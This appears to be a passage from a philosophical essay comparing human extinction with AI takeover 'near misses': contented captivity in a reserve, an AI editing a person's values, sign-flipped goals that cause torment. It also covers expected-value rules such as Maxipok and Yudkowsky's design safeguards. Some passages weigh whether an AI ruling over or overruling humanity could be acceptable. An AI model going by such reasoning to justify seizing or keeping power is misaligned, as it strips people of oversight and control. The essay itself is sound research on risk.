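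When the suffering weight k is above 1, the sum depends on whether the loss of agency is counted in welfare or in a. If c is 4, k is 2 and the loss lowers each captive's welfare to +2, the shortfall of 2 counts as 4 and the sum is −40 billion. If the same loss is counted in a, each captive counts for 1 − 3 = −2 and the sum is −20 billion.

### What extinction takes too

Suppose a free life in a good future would be worth 9 units, of which 5 come from its pleasures and attachments and 4 from living it freely. A captive would keep the 5 but lose the 4, while extinction would remove both. Captivity is therefore 4 units worse than the free life, and extinction is 9 units worse. Subtracting the lost 4 from the captive's 5 would be unfair, because it would count the loss from captivity but not the loss from extinction.

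If losing agency is bad because it deprives people of something good, extinction deprives them of it at least as completely. The deprivation is a reason to prefer freedom to the reserve, but not extinction to the reserve. In the model, we would have to add the same loss to D, the special badness of extinction, so the loss would cancel out of the comparison.

Even a much stronger claim about agency leads to the same conclusion. If pleasure, friendship and knowledge were worth nothing to a person who isn't free, the captives' lives would fall from +5 to zero, and the reserve would be equal in value to extinction, not worse.

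A positive critical level does make a difference. If c is 3 and the lack of freedom reduces each captive's welfare from +5 to +2, every new life in the reserve counts for −1. The reserve could then be worse than extinction even though the only harm to the captives is a deprivation. As before, the critical level applies only to people born after the takeover.

Someone could object that a child born in the reserve lacks freedom, and that this loss has no counterpart in extinction, which deprives only people who exist, because a child who is never born lacks nothing. But the same reasoning applies to pleasure. If nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never starts, the captives' pleasures cannot count in favour of the reserve, though everything they lack would still count against it. Even free people lack some good things, so this view would imply that almost every new life makes the world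 worse, which is close to Benatar's conclusion.

### Domination as an evil

Domination might be more than the absence of freedom, just as pain is more than the absence of pleasure. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) bases an argument about AI on Pettit's theory of domination. According to Pettit, you dominate someone to the extent that you can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices they are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces you to respect the interests of the people affected, as they understand them.

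The definition concerns what you could do, whether or not you do it. Luck gives Pettit's example of a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. Sparrow concludes that a friendly superintelligent AI would make us its pets, however kindly it treated us.

Governments also interfere in people's lives, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate citizens who can challenge their decisions. Sparrow adds that the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks it would dominate us even if it were certain never to want to harm us, because it could if it wanted to.

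The reserve is a clear case of domination by this standard, but Bales discusses rival standards that Allen describes. On one, power over people is not domination if it benefits them, so a reserve that gave its captives good lives might not dominate them. On another, power over people is domination unless it is exercised for their benefit. An AI that kept humans as we keep pandas, because it likes the species to exist, would then dominate them however well they lived. Bales leans towards the second standard, and adds that the harm of domination must then be weighed against any benefits.

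Clean extinction ends domination because it leaves nobody to dominate. Whether this counts in favor of extinction depends on why freedom matters. If freedom is a good that people have, like knowledge, the absence of masters doesn't make an empty world better, because nobody there is free. But an empty world is better in one respect if subjection is an evil that people suffer, like pain, since nobody there is subject to anyone. These two views are easy to confuse under Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination.

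Even if subjection is an evil, it may be too small to make the reserve at +5 worse than extinction. It would have to outweigh everything else in a life that is good for the person living it. People have sometimes chosen death over slavery, but the slavery they faced was also cruel, so their choice is weak evidence about a captivity in which everyone is content. Sparrow calls the friendly AI's rule disastrous for humanity, but uses this as a reason not to build the AI and does not compare it with extinction. Sparrow also concedes that in some circumstances we perhaps should agree to become an AI's pet. Those circumstances would surely include one where the alternative is everyone's death.

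Luck doubts that being dominated is always so bad. He argues that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, who could also interfere in our choices and whom we could never overthrow, so anyone convinced by it should hope that even a perfectly good God does not exist. Luck then compares two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against our interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can overrule us and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second, although the AI dominates us, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so.

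This is a better defence of an aligned AI than of the reserve, since Luck requires the ruler to try to leave us as much freedom as possible. A near-miss AI that confines people because it likes to preserve things does not meet that condition. But Luck's argument suggests that how bad domination is depends partly on who has the power and why. Pettit also allows that domination comes in degrees.

Sparrow's version would also count against an aligned superintelligence. If a were 6 for everyone whom a superintelligence could overpower, the reserve would score −1 per person, and a flourishing future would drop from +50 to +44. A finite a can therefore place a poor captivity below extinction and a splendid one above it. Someone who thinks that no amount of welfare makes up for domination would have to rank both futures below extinction.

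Gradual disempowerment may involve no domination. Kulveit and colleagues do not think it needs AI systems with goals of their own, and Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI and control, notes that domination seems to require agents on both ends. If markets and institutions drifted out of human control, nobody would be dominating us, just as nobody dominated people in the Ice Age. The loss of control would then be a deprivation, which cannot by itself make a life worse than no life. The more extreme cultural scenario in their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, is different because AI systems exploit human weaknesses and manipulate people, overriding their judgment for the systems' own ends.

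### Being remade

Having one's mind altered is another possible evil that extinction doesn't involve. Ines, the teacher whom the AI edited to want only to tend its garden, can no longer form her own aims. If that is only a deprivation, death would have taken the same capacity along with everything else. But if the edit was an evil done to her, it might count against her survival in a way that nothing about extinction does.

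But killing Ines would also be an evil done to her, so we have to compare two violations. Carlsmith describes a Nazi who is about to kill five children. It is permissible to shoot the Nazi, and Carlsmith thinks it would also be permissible to fire a dart that permanently makes the Nazi kind and disloyal to Hitler, even though the Nazi would never consent. If being remade were always much worse than being killed, shooting the Nazi would be gentler than using the dart, which is hard to believe.

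Carlsmith nevertheless calls it an especially horrible kind of coercion to rewrite a person's mind directly by force. The dart replaces murderous values with better ones, whereas Ines was a good teacher and mother who threatened nobody. The dart case is evidence against a general rule that editing a person's mind is worse than death, but someone could still think that being edited was worse than death for Ines.

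People whom the AI creates have no earlier selves to violate, but C. S. Lewis thought that choosing people's values for them could still enslave them. In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses at length, Lewis imagines one generation gaining enough control over human nature to decide the values of everyone who comes later. He calls the few who decide the "conditioners". Even with powerful machines, later people would be weaker than their ancestors, because the conditioners would already have settled how they would use those machines.

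Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they did it within a morality that bound them too. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith replies that Lewis confuses changing a person's values with changing which person exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. This does not rewrite Alice's brain, because she is never created. Knowing what Bob would choose does not make him a slave either, since nobody has caged or threatened him and he can think as long as he likes before acting on what he loves. Using your own freedom to create him does not reduce his.

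Neither Carlsmith's view nor Lewis's makes choosing people's values an evil unique to near misses. On Carlsmith's view, an AI that creates people who love its garden doesn't dominate them merely by choosing what they will love. Lewis's argument implies that humans who used an aligned AI to settle the values of the future would be tyrants too, unless an objective morality guided them. Carlsmith thinks this argument would condemn even ordinary parents if there is no such morality.

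Carlsmith agrees that someone could still create people tyrannically, as when a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself who are loyal to the regime. For people who already exist, it matters whether they consent, understand what will happen to them, and can refuse, and whether the influence works through argument or direct changes to the brain. The created gardeners could not consent to being made, but neither could anyone else. They are worse off than Bob if the AI would stop them from leaving or rewrite them as soon as they began to want something new.

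The table applies both readings to people who are content, with c and D at zero.

| Who | If lost agency is a deprivation | If subjection or remaking is an evil |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited captives in the reserve | better than extinction | worse only if subjection outweighs the rest of their lives |
| Ines, edited after the takeover | better, if she survives the edit and her years are good | worse only if the edit and her subjection outweigh her remaining years |
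| Gardeners the AI creates | better | worse only if subjection outweighs the rest of their lives; the choice of their values adds little |

### Lives without power

Most people in history had almost no say in humanity's course. A medieval peasant could not vote, and often could not leave the village without a lord's permission, but few of us think it would have been better if no peasant had ever lived. This limits how large a harm lost agency can be. If a peasant's life had a welfare of +3 and the world was better for it, then the harm of the peasant's subjection was less than 3.

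The limit applies only approximately to an AI's captives. Custom, the Church and the threat of revolt restrained the lords, and the peasants' descendants eventually became free, whereas nothing would restrain the AI and its rule would never end. Someone who thinks hope made the peasant's subjection bearable can set a higher value of a for the captives. But if hopelessness harms the captives by making them despair, that harm belongs in w.

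One reply to Kulveit and colleagues compares humanity to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost most of their relative power, but the economy grew, many of them were no worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems might similarly outgrow us while trading with us and respecting our property. If AI systems can be harmed or benefited, their flourishing would also matter morally.

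Critics of the analogy doubt that the peaceful version would happen. They ask what humans would have left to trade once machines did everything better, and whether chimpanzees could have devised laws to keep humans out of their habitat. If it did happen, the aristocrats would be a good example of disenfranchisement that did little harm. But they are a poor comparison for the reserve, because they lost power over other people without falling under anyone else's arbitrary power. The law still protected them, and they could argue, vote and go to court.

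*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Sven Nyholm, who challenges the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. The question is difficult partly because people can have collective control without individual autonomy, or autonomy without control. On Bales's Earth, people run their own lives but have no influence over the galaxy. Conversely, if a single human dictator decided everything, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still shape civilisation.

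People can also lose autonomy over their own judgments. *Who's in Charge* (2026) studies how people who use AI assistants can become disempowered, for instance by making value judgments that aren't authentically their own. An AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks this even if it is trying to help. Voters in a democracy could lose this kind of autonomy by taking all their opinions from a chatbot, while captives in the reserve might keep it by arguing sincerely about how to live.

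Each of the ten billion captives would have had only a tiny share in steering humanity, so losing that share can hardly outweigh a good life. If a is large for each person, it has to be because they are in somebody's power or have been remade, and human rulers can also hold people in their power and remake them. Anyone who thinks the contented reserve is worse than extinction should therefore think the same of an equally comfortable and permanent human dictatorship.

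## Choosing when the premises are uncertain

People working on AI can only make some futures more likely and others less likely, and they have to do so without knowing which ethical premises are right.

Under Bostrom's Maxipok, the best-known rule for such choices, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Extinction, a permanent reserve and a sign flip are all existential catastrophes, so Maxipok gives no guidance about an action that only shifts probability from one to another.

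### The term for how bad a catastrophe is

Forethought argues against Maxipok by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and G the average value of the future if we avoid it. P₀ and G₀ are their values if we do nothing, and P₁ and G₁ their values if we act. The gain from acting is

(P₁ − P₀)G₀ + P₁(G₁ − G₀)

The first part, which Forethought calls existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, comes from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

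Reducing existential risk can conflict with improving civilization's long-term trajectory. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make all later civilization 5 percent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

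This formula is exact only if every action leaves the average value of a catastrophe, L, unchanged, so that L can serve as the zero point. Otherwise the expected value of the future is PG + (1 − P)L, and subtracting its value without the action from its value with the action gives

(P₁ − P₀)(G₀ − L₀) + P₁(G₁ − G₀) + (1 − P₁)(L₁ − L₀)

The new term is the chance that a catastrophe still happens, multiplied by how much the action changes the value of a catastrophe. An action that turned a sign flip into clean extinction would not change P or G, so its whole benefit would be in this term.

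Forethought measures value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe and leaves the term out. It also grants Maxipok's defenders the assumption that bad futures differ from one another far less than they differ from good ones. The essay's shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction", which does not fit a sign flip. But the full essay also describes the missing term in words, arguing that if badness has no lower limit, the best action could be to make some very bad futures less bad.

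Bostrom wrote that Maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, most useful if likely futures are nearly all either very good or very bad. In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter defends a weaker version of this idea, on which most permanent departures from the best path leave a future less than 10 percent as good. Even if that is true, futures below that threshold can differ greatly in value. If the best future is worth 100, they include one worth 9, an empty one worth 0 and a tormented one worth −1,000. Another commenter points out that Maxipok is easier to agree on, since rival countries might all promise not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. Rival countries could probably also agree not to build an AI that might torment everyone.

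### A choice with three outcomes

Suppose flourishing has a 60 percent chance, extinction 35 percent and distorted survival 5 percent, and their values are +100, 0 and −80. An action lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points, raising the chance of flourishing by one point and of distorted survival by two.

The two-part formula gives +1, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by one point. The full formula gives −0.6, because the average value of a catastrophe also falls, from −10 to about −14.4. Distorted survival now makes up 7 of the 39 points of catastrophe risk instead of 5 of 40. Adding up the three outcomes directly also gives −0.6, since one more point of flourishing adds 1 and two more points of distorted survival subtract 1.6.

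If extinction has a value of zero, the action is worth taking only if distorted survival is less than half as bad as flourishing is good, which here means a value above −50. If extinction is bad in itself and has a value of −20, moving three percentage points of probability away from it adds 0.6 to the action's expected value, and the break-even value of distorted survival drops to −80.

Someone can therefore rank a distorted survival below extinction and still have good reason to risk it. With c = 2 and k = 1.5, the ten billion misconfigured minds summed to −6 billion, while a flourishing future of 10¹⁶ people at +50 was worth 4.8 × 10¹⁷. The action would gain 4.8 × 10¹⁵ from the extra chance of flourishing and lose only 120 million from the extra chance of misconfigured minds. Even if the near miss had as many people as the flourishing future, its lives would have to average below −24 to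 reverse the choice. A sign flip at −100 would reverse it, whereas the misconfigured minds average only −0.6.

These figures depend on counting the happiness of future people. On a simple reading of the procreation asymmetry, happy new lives add no value, so the value of flourishing comes mostly from people already alive. The misery in a cosmic near miss where one life in ten was miserable would then outweigh that value many times over. But so would the misery in a flourishing future if even a tiny share of its 10¹⁶ lives were miserable.

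Views that put a limit on goodness but none on badness also make the downside much larger. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, and notes that most of us would not give it up for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. This suggests that the utopia is already close to as good as a future can be. Forethought then imagines an "infernotopia", in which the solar system's resources support a vast number of beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. If so, a technology that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 percent. (Forethought gives the condition as a chance below 10 percent, apparently a slip.)

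Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If the utopia is near the upper limit on goodness and suffering can grow with the resources used to produce it, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any chance of that future above one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. Forethought treats this as a problem for defending Maxipok by appeal to a limit on goodness.

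A commenter on the EA Forum replies that vast numbers of lives not worth living are unlikely, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat against altruists. The reply is fairly persuasive about futures in which people control their own lives, but much less so about a near miss, where an AI that wanted humans to exist could prevent suicide.

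### Calculations in which death is the worst outcome

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when launching a superintelligence would increase the life expectancy of people now alive. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

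(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom's later models add quality of life, discounting and risk aversion, but quality of life is always positive in them.

The formula leaves out permanent servitude, which a LessWrong commenter raised in reply to the paper. Suppose the risk of failure is 90 percent. The 10 percent chance of success is worth 140 years, well above the 40 from waiting. Now suppose that 5 of the 90 percentage points are permanent servitude instead of death, and that the AI extends the captives' lives to 1,400 years too. If a year of servitude is as bad as a good year is good, servitude subtracts 70 years and launching is still better than waiting. If it is twice as bad, servitude subtracts 140 years and launching is much worse. The two choices are equal when a year of servitude is about 1.4 times as bad as a good year is good.

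The result depends heavily on how long the servitude lasts. If the captives lived only 40 years, servitude twice as bad as a good life is good would subtract just 4 years. The medicine that makes success so valuable would also make captivity far worse by prolonging it.

Bostrom sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and digital minds with moral status, along with the interests of people who do not yet exist. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out misconfigured minds, but a weaker one for leaving out servitude, which would happen to people alive today. Bostrom also notes that the 97 percent refers only to extinction, and that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100 percent because some people would probably survive. That counts every survivor as a gain, which is right if they live in a pleasant reserve but wrong if they survive under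 an AI with a sign flip.

Economists have made a similar assumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Their model scores how well people live at any moment by consumption alone, and consumption never falls below subsistence. The lowest possible score for the living is therefore zero, the same as for the dead. Under one of their settings for risk aversion, the score is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. People whom an AI tormented while supplying them with twice what they needed to survive would score +0.5.

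Growiec and Prettner use "doom" for both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and they mention suffering under an AI's rule as one way things could go wrong. Their formula cannot represent that suffering unless it reduces consumption or leads to death. They conclude that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to make AI safer. Including fates worse than death would strengthen the case for most safety work but weaken it for work that mostly turned extinction into miserable survival.

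### Near-miss risk and alignment effort

Some safety work could turn a catastrophe into a near miss. In one version of Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, and people discount future years at 3 percent. The best time to launch is then after 11.3 years, when the risk has fallen to about 15 percent. The model counts all 35 percentage points of avoided risk as success, but some could be near misses instead.

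On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik draws near-miss risk as a hump-shaped function of alignment research. With no alignment research, the risk would be close to zero, because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect alignment research, it would be zero. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0 or 100 percent. More alignment research increases near-miss risk if we are before the peak and reduces it if we are past it.

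A simple invented model shows how this affects the choice. An AI comes to care about people with probability q. If it does, it also has probability q of getting the details right. Alignment work raises q. The chance of extinction is 1 − q, of a near miss q(1 − q), and of success q².

| q | Extinction | Near miss | Success | A little more work is worthwhile if a near miss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
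| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | less than a quarter as bad as success is good |
| 0.25 | 75% | 19% | 6% | less bad than success is good |
| 0.4 | 60% | 24% | 16% | less than four times as bad as success is good |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | any value below success |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% | any value below success |

In the three-outcome example, the action moved two points to distorted survival for each one it moved to flourishing. A small improvement shifts the odds in the same ratio when q is one sixth. Near-miss risk is 9 percent both when q is 0.1 and when it is 0.9, but raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 moves 80 points from extinction to success. Work that looks harmful at the start can therefore be well worth doing if people finish it. The danger is launching an AI before the work is finished. Raising q from 0.1 to only 0.5 adds 24 points to success and 16 to near misses, which is worthwhile only if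 a near miss is less than one and a half times as bad as success is good.

The real chances of clearing the two hurdles may differ, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik's curve also leaves out other sources of suffering, such as simulations run by a paperclip maximizer. Tomasik concludes that anyone worried about near misses probably has better options than pushing for more or less alignment research in general, such as supporting work specifically on avoiding near misses.

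Tomasik also shows with a rough calculation how a sign flip could make good values dangerous. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that aims to minimize suffering can remove at most that millionth, but with its sign flipped, it creates the maximum. If the chance of a flip is one in 100,000, giving the AI this goal adds ten times as much expected suffering as it could remove. The break-even chance is one in a million. The problem does not arise when the goal is to maximize something rare by default, like happiness or paperclips, because a flipped AI that minimized it would have little to destroy.

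Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI. The calculation also assumes that an AI without the goal of reducing suffering could not be flipped into causing torment. But an AI with ordinary human values could be, since people hate torment even when reducing it is not their main aim.

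The safest goal depends on the kind of near miss. An AI that valued only happiness would be harmless after a sign flip, because it would only prevent happiness. Without a flip, though, it would want to fill space with happy minds and could easily produce misconfigured ones. An AI that wanted only to reduce suffering would have no reason to create those minds, but a sign flip would be as bad as possible, because the AI would then maximize suffering. Widening our moral concern has a similar drawback. If people persuaded an AI to care about insects, a sign flip might fill the future with tormented ants.

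### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep an AI far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. An AI that contains an exact description of human values, V, violates this principle because a single sign error could turn it into an AI that minimizes V. The description would also reveal which threat would work best if someone tried to blackmail the AI, and that might make the threat more likely to be carried out.

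One possible patch is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy that makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome under U. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper bearing a particular meaningless string of characters. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to make them rather than to torture anyone.

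The patch fails because the AI would have a reason to remove it. Nobody would make those pieces of paper unless an AI's goals singled them out, so the AI can best prevent them by building a successor without W. The successor would have only V, and a sign flip would again be disastrous.

Yudkowsky then considers revising the patch by choosing an event that we don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give W. If W has too much weight, the AI spends all its effort preventing a trivial event and neglects V. If W has too little, a flipped AI may gain more by minimizing V than by causing the event.

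Yudkowsky's deeper solution is never to give an early AI a full description of human values, especially of the things that people would rather die than suffer. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators had not approved. If the sign of its goals were flipped, it could not aim for anything worse than paperclips, because it would lack the information to identify such an outcome. He therefore advises against making an early AI infer human values in general. If it learns from labelled examples, people could give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label.

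This would be difficult with language models, because they learn from human writing that describes torture in great detail. Yudkowsky accepts that simple errors might lead an AI to the true V even with shared labels. Another drawback of the shared label is that an AI that could not tell death from something worse would not try to avoid the worse outcome if it had to choose.

Designers cannot stay far away from every AI that could cause extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, which is very close in design to one that gives −34. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay far away from those, and Yudkowsky thinks such fates are bad enough that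 even tiny chances of them are worth reducing.

Maxipok considers only the probability of an OK outcome, so it doesn't count a shift from distorted survival to extinction as an improvement. Suppose better design moves two percentage points of probability from distorted survival, valued at −80, to extinction, valued at 0, and leaves the 60 percent chance of flourishing unchanged. The probability of an OK outcome stays the same, but the expected value rises by 1.6. If the distorted survival results from a sign flip in the AI's goals, almost every view on which some outcomes are worse than extinction would favor the change. If it is a reserve where humans live contentedly, the change would make things worse on many views.

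### Dividing belief between ethical views

Someone who is unsure which view is right could choose the action with the best expected value across all of them, weighting each view by their credence (degree of belief) in it. This requires the views to share a scale. One view might rate a distorted survival at −10 and another at −200, but a unit may not mean the same thing on both.

Suppose Maya has 75 percent credence in the first of these views and 25 percent in the second. Both rate flourishing at +100 and extinction at 0. The action in the three-outcome example is worth +0.8 on the first view and −3 on the second. Forethought lists several ways of putting such views on one scale. The table shows the results of three of them if these three outcomes are the only possible ones.

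| What both views must agree on | First view | Second view | Expected value | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between the best outcome and zero | +0.8 | −3 | −0.15 | no |
| The gap between the best and worst outcomes | +0.73 | −1 | +0.30 | yes |
| The gap between the worst outcome and zero | +8 | −1.5 | +5.63 | yes |

Maya's beliefs about ethics are the same in every row. In the last row, the first view has the most influence because its worst outcome is mild. Multiplying that view's values by 10 to move its worst outcome from −10 to −100 also raises flourishing from 100 to 1,000. Forethought's other methods equalize the spread of values across all outcomes, or start from one shared comparison, such as how much worse the world is if somebody stubs a toe. Philosophers disagree about which method is correct, and even about whether such comparisons have any meaning.

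Some methods also give too much influence to extreme views. In Forethought's example, the best use of resources might be ten, a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than an ordinary one. If each claim is at least a hundred times more extreme than the one before but only ten times less credible, it adds at least ten times as much to the expected value. The most extreme claim therefore always dominates, and the total grows without limit as more extreme claims are added.

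Lexical threshold views cause the same problem for bad outcomes, in a stronger form. If no amount of welfare can make up for one tortured life, then on a scale shared with ordinary views that life is infinitely bad. Even if Maya's credence in the lexical view were one in a billion, the expected loss from any chance of a tortured life would be infinite. She would have to reject anything that increased that chance, even if she were almost certain that the view was false, and she would have to prefer extinction to almost any flourishing future.

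She might also give a tiny credence to the opposite view, that the end of humanity is infinitely bad. Her calculation would then contain an infinite loss on both sides and give no answer. She could avoid this by ignoring very small credences, but any cutoff is arbitrary, and many people who have thought about extreme suffering give the lexical view more than a tiny credence.

Giving every view the same gap between its best and worst outcomes stops the lexical view from swamping the others. But if the worst future contains 10¹⁶ equally bad tortured lives, a single tortured life takes up only one part in 10¹⁶ of that gap, so the lexical view would have almost no influence on the case it was meant to decide.

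Maya could instead act on the view she finds most plausible, which would mean taking the action. This avoids comparing scales, but it ignores how much is at stake on the other view. The result also depends on how she counts views. If she split the first view into three versions with 25 percent credence each, none of them would be more plausible than the second view.

Bostrom has suggested treating ethical views as delegates in a parliament. Each view gets seats in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for a lexical view would care much more about preventing a sign flip than about ruling out a reserve where a few people might have terrible illnesses. Delegates for the total view would care most about the chance of flourishing. The two groups might agree to continue alignment work, provided designers keep early systems from representing the worst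 outcomes and do not launch an AI while a near miss is likely. The terms would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. A delegate who would otherwise get extinction has a stronger bargaining position than one who would get a sign flip.
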